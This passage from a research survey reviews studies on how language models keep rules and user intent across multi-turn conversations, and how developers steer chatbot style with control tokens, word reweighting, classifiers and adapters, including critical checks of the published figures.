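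Zhu and Yuan then make two copies of the conversation. In one, the user asks the next ordinary question, and another model judges whether the reply answers it and obeys the rule. In the other, the user asks the model to list its current instructions. Because the copies are separate, the request to list the rules can't prompt the model to follow them.

The seven models produced 875 scored replies, 125 each. These covered five kinds of rule (numbers, format, role, remembered facts and conditional rules) at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12.

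| Model | Passed overall | Passed at turn 3 | Passed at turn 12 | Failures | Could still state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
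| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule. In one of Zhu and Yuan's examples, a user tells GPT-5.4 never to recommend anything over $50, and eight turns later it recommends $349 headphones. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes like a Victorian letter-writer for eight turns, then drops the style when the user writes something emotional.

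Gemini accounts for 47 of the 79 failures, so the overall results depend heavily on one model. With Gemini excluded, models could still state the rule in a similar share of failures, 84.4%, but that is only 27 of 32 cases. Comparisons between kinds of rule are even less reliable, because each model had only 25 replies per kind and the published scores are inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini's five category scores average 89.0%, but its overall score is 98.4%.

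The results also show little sign of forgetting over time. The average pass rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so the length of the conversation explains few of the failures at turn 12. The simplest explanation for the rest is that models sometimes fail to follow a rule no matter how recently they received it.

Models may follow instructions less reliably in longer conversations, but the evidence is mixed. In a test of 40 conversations, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell to 82.5% by turn 50 and Gemini's fell to 32.5%. In a separate check of 12 conversations, GPT-5.4 obeyed the rule 91.7% of the time at both turn 12 and turn 50.

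A smaller follow-up also casts doubt on the 88.6%. Zhu and Yuan took 70 replies and scored obedience to the rule separately from the answer to the user's question. Of the 30 replies that failed, 13 broke the rule and 17 obeyed it but answered the question badly. In 10 of the 13 that broke the rule, the model couldn't state it either, which is the reverse of the main result. In another ten replies, a model obeyed a rule it couldn't state. Most of these odd cases came from Gemini and Claude. The sample is small, but it leaves the true share of "remembered but not followed" cases very uncertain.

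The most convincing cases involve counting. At turn 50, the six models other than Gemini could state every numerical rule in the test but followed the rules in only 19 of 24 replies. All five failures required the model to count something in its own reply, so they look like trouble carrying out the rule rather than a loss of memory. A model that writes one token at a time has to keep track of how much it has written, and being able to state a three-item limit doesn't help if it loses count.

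For other rules, it is harder to distinguish not using a message from not acting on it. A model might find a rule when the user asks for a list of all current instructions but overlook it when the user asks about headphones, because only the first request directs the model to the rule. This would be the same problem as overlooking a fact in the middle of a long document.

### Restating the rules at every turn

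Repeating a rule helped a good deal, even when the model could already state the rule but didn't apply it. Zhu and Yuan's remedy, Structured State Anchoring, adds a labelled list of the current rules to the input at every turn, so the model always has a recent copy. It also rewrites each rule as a condition that software can check, such as "the reply has exactly three items". If a reply fails the check, the software has the model try again, up to twice.

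| Model at turn 12 | No reminder | Simple reminder | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% |

Gemini gained the most, 24.4 percentage points. Part of that gain came from the extra attempts the full method gives the model, but Zhu and Yuan attribute most of the effect to restating the rules in a list. Adding the list made the text about 13% longer.

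The exact size of the gain is doubtful. Gemini had 25 pass-or-fail replies at turn 12, and neither 54.0% nor 78.4% is a possible score out of 25. It had 125 replies across all five turns, and 78.4% is a possible score out of 125. Gemini scored 62.4% on those replies without help, so if that is the right comparison, it gained 16 points. The simple reminder and the full method improved all four models, though, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

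Restating a rule becomes harmful once the rule is out of date. Zhu and Yuan also ran conversations in which the user changed or withdrew the rule. When the models had only the conversation, they followed the old rule in 1 of 35 replies. When the software kept restating the old rule, they followed it in 26 of 35. When the software updated its list of rules, they never followed the old one.

Restaurant software that repeats "no nuts" at every turn must also detect when the customer writes that the guest with the allergy isn't coming. Rule-based systems have the same problem with their explicit dialogue state. If the component that updates that state misses the message, the bot will keep advising the whole party to avoid nuts.

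## Why do models do worse when a task is spread over several turns?

In the tests of forgetting, the user stated each fact or rule in full in a single message. In practice, people often spread a request over several messages. A customer might write "I need a table", then add the date, then the number of guests, and mention a wheelchair only when the bot suggests the upstairs room. Models do much worse on such requests than when all the details arrive together, even though the messages are short and recent and should be easy to find. One reason is that models answer before they have enough information and then build on that answer. Later experiments suggest that this explains only part of the drop in performance, and that some of the rest may come from how researchers score the conversations.

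### The same request, whole and in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used more than 200,000 simulated conversations to compare tasks given in one turn with tasks spread over several. They tested 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 requests from existing tests, covering six types of task. Four types have right or wrong answers: writing a Python function, querying a database, calling software functions ("actions") and solving school maths problems. The other two, captioning a table and summarising documents, get a score from 0 to 100.

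The team split each request into pieces, the first of which states the general goal. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces. The tested model could therefore try several times and needed only one correct answer, which should have made the split-up version easier. The researchers checked 200 conversations by hand and found that mistakes by the simulated user spoiled only about 2% of them.

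All 15 models did worse overall when the request was split over several turns. Laban and colleagues give three different figures for the loss. In their introduction, the average score falls from about 90% to 65%, a drop of 25 percentage points. Their headline figure of 39% is a relative drop, meaning that models kept on average 61% of the score they got with complete requests. They give the third figure, 35%, in a caption without explaining it. It may be a drop in percentage points on the four right-or-wrong tasks, where the published scores average about 84% for complete requests and 49% for split ones. Those averages don't match the 90% and 65% either, so 39% is the safest figure to quote.

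To check whether splitting the requests had garbled them, the team also gave models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. Scores stayed at 95.1% of the level for the original requests, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss. The number of pieces also made little difference. In a smaller test with 31 requests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already much less reliable when the request came in two parts.

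The loss did not appear in translation. Both models translated a German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when the user supplied it all at once. Each new pair of sentences does not change the earlier translation, whereas a new condition in a maths problem can change the entire answer.

### Lost ability or lost reliability?

Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times in each version, which let them separate a model's best performance from its consistency. If *S* is the set of ten scores, and P₉₀ and P₁₀ are its 90th and 10th percentiles, then

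$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Suppose a model averages 60% on ten requests. It might always solve six of them and never solve the other four, which gives it an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solve the last, which makes both figures 90. The second model can solve more of the requests, but not reliably.

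Splitting up the requests lowered aptitude (the 90th-percentile score) by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs on the same request differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less reliable rather than less able. This is fair, but their measures exaggerate the contrast on right-or-wrong tasks. Two successes in ten runs are enough to put the 90th percentile at 100, so a model that drops from ten successes to five on every request loses no aptitude, while its unreliability goes from 0 to 100.

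Turning off random sampling did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete requests, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 on split-up requests, even with randomness also turned off for the simulated user. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a word, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### How an early answer persists

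In one of the maths problems, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He needs 60 and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt every hour, he gains only 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours.

In the split-up version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add, one at a time, that the fight is with his sister, that he can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that some melt. Before learning about the melting, a model may reasonably divide 60 by 20 and answer 3 hours. That answer then becomes part of the input for every later turn.

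When the user adds that snowballs melt, the model should start again. But it may try to repair the old answer instead. In 3 hours, 24 snowballs melt, and replacing them takes another 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2 hours, so the model answers 4.2 hours. This looks like a sensible correction, but snowballs also melt during the extra 1.2 hours. Replacing those takes 0.48 hours, and so on. The repairs do eventually add up to 5 hours, but only if the model keeps going:

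$$3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + \dots = \frac{3}{1 - 0.4} = 5$$

This repair example is made up, but Laban and colleagues print a real conversation that went wrong in a similar way. A user asked Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in some baked goods. In its first reply, before the user had given any details, the model invented four pastries. It kept updating its figures for these pastries as real information arrived, and finally gave the calories for only one of the products the user had asked about.

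Timing also mattered across the whole experiment. In code and maths, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that answering early lowered the scores, because a model that waits also has more information for its first attempt. The length of the answers is better evidence. Even correct programs were 27% longer on average when the request came in pieces, which suggests that models kept material from earlier drafts.

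The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others when a task was spread over several turns. Their replies were about a third longer, and Laban and colleagues think longer replies contain more assumptions that the model may later mistake for things the user said.

### Restating what the user has already said

If models did worse only because they forgot the earlier pieces, repeating those pieces should solve the problem. Laban and colleagues tried two versions of this on the four right-or-wrong tasks. One repeated all the pieces in an extra message at the end, and the other repeated the earlier pieces in every message.

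| Version of the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split up | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split up, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Split up, earlier pieces repeated every time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repetition helped, as it did with the rules in StateTrack-Bench, but much of the gap remained. Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, and repeating the pieces in every message recovered less than a fifth. In both versions, the last message contains essentially the same information as the list. The main difference is that the input also includes the model's own earlier replies, so they are the likely cause of the remaining loss.

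As a remedy, Laban and colleagues recommend that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it so far, then paste the result into a new conversation.

### Is the problem mismatched intent?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that the models can still do the tasks but misinterpret what the user wants. They attribute early guesses to training rather than to a malfunction, since developers train assistants to be helpful and people often prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions. In their account, the problem begins when the user continues without correcting the guess and the model treats this as approval.

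Their argument splits the chance of a good reply into two parts. If *C* is the conversation, *I* is a possible intent and *R* is the reply, then

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

A model's success depends on how well it works out what the request is and how well it carries out a clear request. A model that solves 90% of clear problems but identifies the right problem only 60% of the time will succeed about 54% of the time.

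Liu and colleagues therefore added a second language model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request. Across the four right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1% on complete requests (calculated from the four task scores; the paper gives 92.7%). Its average fell to 48.5% when the requests were split over several turns, and the mediator raised it to 72.6%. The mediator also raised GPT-4o-mini from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a memory system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised it only to 56.5%. This supports the view that forgetting facts isn't the main problem.

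Liu and colleagues' explanation for the mediator's success is less convincing. They argue that users leave out information, that models fill the gap with what an average user would want, and that neither larger models nor better training can fix this. But in these conversations the user has supplied everything by the end. Models scored almost as well on the list of pieces as on the original request, and the mediator could not have rebuilt the request if details were missing. One of its rules was to collect the facts the user had given and ignore the AI's replies, so the improvement is just as consistent with the idea that a model's own replies mislead it.

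Models in the original study kept about 60% of their score and lost about 40%. Liu and colleagues also support their argument with a supposedly constant loss across models, but they give that loss as about 60%, which is the share kept.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested more directly whether models know what the user wants. After each turn of a maths conversation, they asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request and had another model mark the answer. GPT-5.1 was right 98% of the time after the user had added two details, 96% after two corrections and 82% after two changes of task. At least on these simple problems, GPT-5.1 rarely misunderstood the request when the user only added details.

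They also had software restate the full, correct request to GPT-5.5 at every turn, so the user's intent was never in doubt. On database questions where the user had changed tasks, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the same questions were asked in a single message. None of the other kinds of conversation reached that level either. A five-point gap on only 100 questions is weak evidence, but the results suggest that misjudged intent is a large part of the problem when the task changes, and perhaps not all of it.

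### When the user changes their mind

A customer might ask for a table on Friday, ask about Saturday, and then decide to stay with Friday. A frame-based system stores only one value for the date, so if it interprets the messages correctly, it ends up with only Friday. A neural model's input still contains both days, so the model has to work out which one applies.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Intent-Eval, a test of how well models do this. It adapts 414 of the right-or-wrong tasks from the original study. In one, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, so the answer is $300. Partway through, the user suggests that the chef bought two bags. The answer becomes $150 if the user then accepts the change, and stays $300 if the user rejects it. In another version, the user only asks two questions about the number of bags,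 such as why it matters for the result.

The table shows the average accuracy of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| What the user does | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the original task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Also asks two clarifying questions | – | 51.0% |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

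Spreading the task over several turns lowered performance by far the most, by 36.3 percentage points. A rejected proposal lowered it by another 8.1 points, but harmless questions from the user also produced more than half of this drop. When everything was in one message, the rejection still lowered performance by 7.5 points, so models have trouble ignoring a withdrawn suggestion even without earlier replies of their own to distract them.

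Chen and colleagues think that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect. In one example, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user proposed raising Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 and answered $8. When any of the ten models tested answered a question correctly without a rejection but wrongly after one, the wrong reply contained the rejected content 59.6% of the time. This probably overstates the problem, because the automatic check covered the whole reply and would count one that mentioned the rejected value only to dismiss it but went wrong elsewhere.

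More rejections lowered accuracy further. In four of the models, accuracy was 20.8 points lower after four rejected proposals than in a conversation without them, compared with 8.1 points lower after four clarifying exchanges.

Code was an exception for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96% on complete coding requests and 93% when they came in pieces, and it stayed at 85% or above in every version spread over several turns. Its lowest score, 83%, came when a single message proposed a change and then rejected it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about as well. But the user changed only the name of the function in these tasks, so they don't test how well Luna would adapt a program to a new purpose. Other strong models were less steady. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% when the user only asked questions about the name.

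### Do the low scores come from the test?

The database scores look suspicious. Five of the eight models answered 45 or 46 of the 107 questions correctly when the request came in pieces, although they ranged from a small Gemma model to GPT-5.6 Luna. All five scored between 92% and 99% on the complete requests. Such different models would be unlikely to get such similar scores unless they all failed many of the same questions, perhaps because of something in the test.

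The simulated user probably doesn't cause the low scores. Chen and colleagues checked 2,317 of its messages that were supposed to reveal part of a task, and 98.6% conveyed the information properly. The original study used a different simulator, and its database scores were also low, averaging about 36%, with 51% for the best model. It also accepted a correct answer at any point, whereas Intent-Eval scores only the final reply.

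The test doesn't hold scores at a fixed level either. After further training, the Gemma model went from 45 correct answers to 69 under the same rules. The test may still account for some of the wrong answers, because training on similar conversations could also teach a model what kind of answer is marked correct. Comparing which questions each model got wrong would help to settle this.

The scoring is more suspect in the actions tasks, where a model has to call several software functions. Llama-3.1-8B, an old and small model, scored 55.8% when the requests came in pieces, compared with 41.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 37.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a user wants the areas of three gardens and describes one garden per message, a model might calculate each area as the details arrive, so that its final reply contains only the third. A person would be satisfied, but a test that expects all three areas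 in the final reply would mark it wrong. The published results don't show how often this happens, but it would explain why stronger models have no advantage on these tasks. It would also explain why ordinary fine-tuning on correct final answers raised the Gemma model's score from 40.4% to 84.6%.

Tack and colleagues' results also suggest that the size of the loss depends on the test. They scripted the user's messages instead of having a model improvise them, and made two changes of each kind per conversation. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy.

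| What the user does | Maths | Database | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the complete request | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Adds details later | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Corrects details | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Changes the task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Does all three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

In maths, GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points lower when the user added details later. In Intent-Eval, which draws on the same collection of school problems, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18 points lower when the task came in pieces. The models differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Changing the task lowered scores more than adding or correcting details did in maths and database work, but not in web research. The software repair test had only 50 problems, so the rise to 90% after corrections could easily be chance. Three other models scored zero on it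 when the user made all three kinds of change. At least one of them, GPT-5.1, often reached the limit of 100 actions per turn, so its zero may not mean it misunderstood the user.

A model may also detect that the topic has changed but still treat earlier messages as relevant. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined unrelated conversations together and asked ten older models to identify where the topic changed and which earlier messages were still relevant. At a change of topic, the correct answer was that no earlier messages were relevant. On one set of everyday chats, GPT-4o-mini detected the changes fairly well, but it listed old messages as relevant at every one of them. GPT-4o did so only 4% of the time.

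### Removing the model's own replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm a model's earlier replies do. They used 2,973 conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in which tasks were split over several turns. They replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write the last reply again.

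The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, a small gain compared with the roughly 19 points the same models lost on average when complete requests were split up. The effect varied widely by task, with scores rising by 22.3 points in actions and falling by 13.3 in code. Earlier drafts of a program are often worth keeping, while a model that can't see its earlier function calls has to make them all in the final reply, which earns a higher score on this test.

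Among the right-or-wrong tasks, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway if the model had simply tried again, because models are so unreliable in such conversations.

The content of the earlier replies mattered more than their length. In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues replaced each reply with "Acknowledged", repeated until it was as long as the original. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 when the word appeared only once.

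They then removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of these, at least one removal improved the result. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and the researchers had picked only conversations with room for improvement. Most removals changed nothing, and about one in ten made the result worse. The researchers also couldn't identify the harmful replies by how recent they were.

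In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations instead of split-up test questions. Replacing all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often gave answers as good as those based on the full history, with about an eighth of the text. One reason is that 36.4% of users' messages made sense on their own. A model has much less to piece together in such conversations than in the simulated ones, so a 39% loss is probably not typical of everyday use. But Huang and colleagues also found that errors and invented facts spread from one reply to the next, as in HalluHard, where models reused their own false references.

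### Training models to recover

Developers can also train a model to rely less on its earlier replies. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the same model, a student and a reference. The student replies in an ordinary conversation where the request is spread over several turns. For each reply before the last, the reference is given the same user messages but none of the student's earlier replies. For the final answer, the reference is also given the complete request. Training moves the student's probabilities for each word towards those of the reference, so the student learns to reply as if its own mistakes weren't in the conversation.

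This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on split-up requests from 52.8% to 66.1%, or from 66.5% to 84.1% of its score on complete requests. Its scores on complete requests changed by no more than 2.3 points on any task. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports even better results with a related method, with five models reaching between 92% and 100% of the scores they originally got when the same pieces came in a single message. These results contradict the claim by Liu and colleagues that training alone can't close the gap, at least for requests whose details all eventually arrive.

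However, the simulated user in *Found in Conversation* never changes its mind. Chen and colleagues trained models for users who do, by showing the reference copy only the version of the task that the user had settled on. Average accuracy across four models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, compared with 47.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. Most of the advantage over fine-tuning came from conversations in which the user accepted a change or never proposed one. When the user rejected a change, the new method scored 38.6% and ordinary fine-tuning 39.1%. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, fell from 37.9% to 23.3% on maths problems with a rejected change.

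## How far can a neural generator be steered, and what does steering cost?

Developers can steer a neural generator towards a style, a topic or a set of rules without writing its replies. They can train it on labelled examples, change the probabilities of words as it writes, use a second model to guide it, or give it written instructions. In the chatbots of 2019 and 2020, mild steering often improved conversations, but strong steering damaged them and sometimes produced gibberish. Models from 2025 and 2026 can follow several instructions and still write well, but they get more answers wrong when they do.

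### Training with control tokens

Control tokens are labels in the input that specify the kind of reply the developer wants. CTRL, the model that often copied its source in Dziri and colleagues' audit, uses them.

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, used the method to control how often a small chatbot asked questions:

1. Software marks each reply in the training conversations according to whether it contains a question mark.
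2. It sorts the replies into 11 groups, numbered 0 to 10. Group 0 has no questions, group 3 has 30% and group 10 has only questions.
3. The model trains on the replies as usual, but with the group number as an extra input at every token.
4. In use, the developer picks a number for the whole conversation, and the model decides which of its messages will be questions.

The share of messages with a question ranged from 1.4% at setting 0 to 97.7% at setting 10. But controls can interfere with one another. When the team also discouraged the bot from reusing pairs of words from its earlier messages, the share at setting 10 fell to 79.7%, because so many questions contain "do you" or "what is".

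A model can learn a control only if its training data contains examples of it. See and colleagues could not teach the bot to avoid repetition this way, because people rarely repeat themselves enough to provide examples. The bot could learn to control a property of the reply alone, such as whether it contains a question mark, but not how closely the reply relates to the user's message, which depends on both messages.

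Control tokens also did well in later work. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (2020) compared ways of steering a chatbot's style, and the best model used a control token. In *Semantic-Enhanced Explainable Finetuning for Open-Domain Dialogues*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2021) had a Chinese chatbot label the emotion, topic words and sentence type (such as a question) of each reply before writing it. A developer can change these labels before the chatbot writes the reply, or read them afterwards to find out where a bad reply went wrong. Human raters found this controllable model's replies more relevant, coherent and informative than those of ordinary models. However, a classifier had labelled the training data, and people agreed with only 77.5% of its emotion labels, which limits how precise the control can be.

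### Reweighting words

Reweighting requires no training. At each step, the software adds a bonus to the log-probability of every word that has the wanted attribute. If *h* is the text so far, the score of a candidate word *w* is

$$\text{score}(w) = \ln p(w \mid h) + b\,f(w)$$

Here *b* is the size of the bonus, and *f*(*w*) is 1 if the word has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The generator outputs the word with the highest score.

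Suppose a restaurant wants its bot to sound more enthusiastic. After "Our soup today is", the model gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "delicious" 0.3. Only "delicious" counts as enthusiastic, so only its log-probability gets a bonus. The gap between the two log-probabilities is ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69, so any larger bonus ranks "delicious" first, and the sentence is as natural as before.

Now suppose the reply so far is "Your table is". The model gives "booked" a probability of 0.6, and the likeliest enthusiastic word, "magnificent", a probability of 0.01. The gap is ln(0.6/0.01), or about 4.09. A bonus of 5 exceeds that gap, so the bot answers a question about a booking with "Your table is magnificent". The bonus multiplies the odds of every enthusiastic word by about 148, whether or not the word fits the sentence.

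See and colleagues used reweighting to make replies less generic. Their *f*(*w*) measured how rare a word was. They calculated ln(*R*/*c*), where *R* is the number of replies in the data and *c* is the number that contain the word, and rescaled it so that the most common word scored 0 and the rarest scored 1. A weight of 4 increases the probability of a word with a rarity of 0.9, relative to a word with a rarity of 0.1, by a factor of about 25. A weight of 10 increases it by a factor of almost 3,000.

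In one example, the user says they are studying law. Without steering, the bot replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A steering weight of 3 added the question "How long have you been studying?" At 7, the reply was "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it was mostly a string of foreign words. The weight at which replies stopped making sense varied by message, so no single weight was safe for all of them. Control tokens changed word rarity less but kept the replies sensible, such as "That sounds like a rewarding career!" at one of the higher settings.

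Reweighting also requires an attribute that software can recognise in single words. To control questions, the team had to use a list of words such as "how" and "what". A penalty on these can block "I'm learning how to knit", and a large bonus can produce "Who? When? How?" But an infinite penalty bans a word outright, much as a grammar does when it restricts a reply, and the team used one to stop the bot from repeating content words.

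### Where more control stopped helping

See and colleagues tested 28 versions of their chatbot. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns and then rated it, mostly on scales from 1 to 4. The table shows average ratings, adjusted for how generous each rater was. Each average has an uncertainty of about 0.1.

| Version | Engaging | Fluent | Made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.04 | 3.36 | 3.68 |
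| No control | 2.29 | 3.09 | 3.35 |
| Less repetition | 2.82 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
| Less repetition, questions in 66% of messages | 2.99 | 3.54 | 3.47 |
| Less repetition, rare words with weight 4 | 2.96 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
| Less repetition, rare words with weight 6 | 2.91 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Less repetition, rare words with weight 8 | 2.39 | 2.54 | 2.87 |
| Strictest repetition control | 2.97 | 3.55 | 3.70 |
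| Strictest repetition control, relatedness with weight 5 | 2.83 | 3.35 | 3.41 |
| Strictest repetition control, relatedness with weight 13 | 2.06 | 2.40 | 2.63 |

Reducing repetition helped most, and it improved fluency and sense as well as engagement. Steering involved no trade-off here because it corrected a fault. Without this control, 47% of the word pairs in the bot's messages had already appeared in one of its earlier messages, compared with 5% for people.

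The further gains from asking questions and using rarer words are less certain. The highest engagement score, 2.99, is only 0.17 above that of the version changed only to repeat itself less. With an uncertainty of about 0.1 on each score and so many versions compared, that difference could be due to chance. Still, in raw scores the best version matched the winner of a 2018 chatbot competition, which had trained on about 12 times as much data.

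Rarer words made the bot more interesting. Crowdworkers preferred the version with a rare-word weight of 6 to the one with only repetition control in 84% of about 300 side-by-side comparisons of conversations. But the bot also made less sense, so developers had to choose how much sense to give up to make it more interesting. At a weight of 8, the bot lost on nearly every measure.

Controlling relatedness never helped in See and colleagues' experiments. After reading 100 examples, the researchers thought a relatedness weight of 5 made the bot less likely to ignore the user, but crowdworkers rated that bot a slightly worse listener. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers mind a dull reply less than a slightly nonsensical one.

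The ratings also show that "fluency" is a narrow measure. The bot with less repetition scored as high as people for fluency, but only 2.40 for seeming human, compared with 3.35 for people.

### Guiding generation with a classifier

A fixed bonus for a word is the same wherever the word appears. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) replaced it with a classifier that estimates, for each candidate word, how likely the finished text is to have the desired attribute.

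The method follows from Bayes' rule. Let *h* be the text so far, *w* a candidate for the next word, and *a* the event that the finished text has the attribute. The probability that *w* comes next and the text also ends up with the attribute can be written in two ways:

$$p(w \mid h, a)\,p(a \mid h) = p(a \mid h, w)\,p(w \mid h)$$

Dividing both sides by *p*(*a* | *h*) gives

$$p(w \mid h, a) = \frac{p(a \mid h, w)\,p(w \mid h)}{p(a \mid h)}$$

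The left side is the probability of each word in texts that have the attribute, which is what the developer wants. The denominator is the same for every candidate word, so the software can ignore it. The software multiplies the model's probability for each word by the classifier's estimate, then rescales the products to sum to one.

For the soup, the classifier might give the reply a 20% chance of ending up enthusiastic after "good" and 80% after "delicious". The products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so "delicious" becomes twice as likely as "good". For the table, the chance after "booked" might be 30%, because the reply could still say that the staff can't wait to see the customer. Its product is 0.18, while "magnificent" can score at most 0.01. So the bot says the table is booked and can be enthusiastic later in the sentence.

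Yang and Klein trained the classifier to predict from the beginning of a text whether the whole text would have the attribute. They cut each training text at every word and gave each beginning the whole text's label. The method can't guarantee the attribute, because the classifier's estimates are imperfect and the software evaluates only the 200 most likely words at each step.

Yang and Klein tested their classifier by having GPT-2 complete rhyming couplets from the first lines of Shakespeare's closing couplets. A program checked the rhythm, the rhyme and whether the line ended a sentence. GPT-2 never succeeded alone, but it succeeded 44% of the time with the classifier. An automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44, and average perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, rose from 44.3 to 70.9.

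Automatic scores penalise unusual writing as well as bad writing, so those changes don't necessarily mean a loss of quality. Shakespeare's own lines got a grammar score of 0.29 and a perplexity of 333.8. The scores can show that steering changed the text, but people have to judge whether it made the text worse.

### Did steered chatbots stay fluent?

In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) steered DialoGPT towards six styles and topics: positive, negative, questions, business, sport, and science and technology. They concluded that they could do this "without losing fluency", and Madotto's doctoral thesis, *Taming the Beast* (2021), repeats the claim.

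They compared reweighting with two methods that change the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates word probabilities. The first method, PPLM, works as follows:

1. A classifier reads the activations and estimates whether the reply has the wanted style.
2. The software calculates which small change to the stored activations would raise that estimate.
3. It makes the change, with a penalty for moving the word probabilities far from the original ones, and repeats these steps several times.
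4. The model chooses the next token using the altered activations.

This took 148.5 seconds per token, so a 20-token reply would take about 50 minutes. The team therefore used replies from PPLM to train adapters, which are small extra layers inside the model. Each style's adapter adds less than 1.5% to the number of parameters, and with adapters the model needed 0.123 seconds per token.

| Method | Perplexity | Negative when required | Average for five styles and topics |
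|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 39.60 | 19% | 44% |
| Reweighting | 53.03 | 29% | 47% |
| PPLM | 45.86 | 52% | 65% |
| Adapters | 41.57 | 73% | 83% |

The last two columns show how often a separate classifier detected the required style or topic. The averages are calculated from the five published scores. The paper's own averages, from 33% to 70%, are lower and don't match those scores, but the order is the same.

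Adapters gave by far the most control with the smallest rise in perplexity. But the perplexity figures understate the increases for replies, because they also cover the preceding conversation, which was the same for every method. If replies made up a third of the text, reweighting would have raised the perplexity of the replies alone by a factor of about 2.4, rather than the 1.3 in the table, and adapters would have raised it by about 16%, rather than 5%.

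Plain DialoGPT was also partly steered, because for every method the software generated ten replies and kept the one that best matched the required style. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much fluency the chatbot lost compared with normal use.

Human judges saw two replies to the same conversation and chose the more human one, both or neither. The methods did not differ significantly, with 210 judgments for each pair. This is weak evidence that no fluency was lost, because judges often chose "both". If only about 100 judgments picked a single reply, a method could lose 59 to 41 without the difference being significant.

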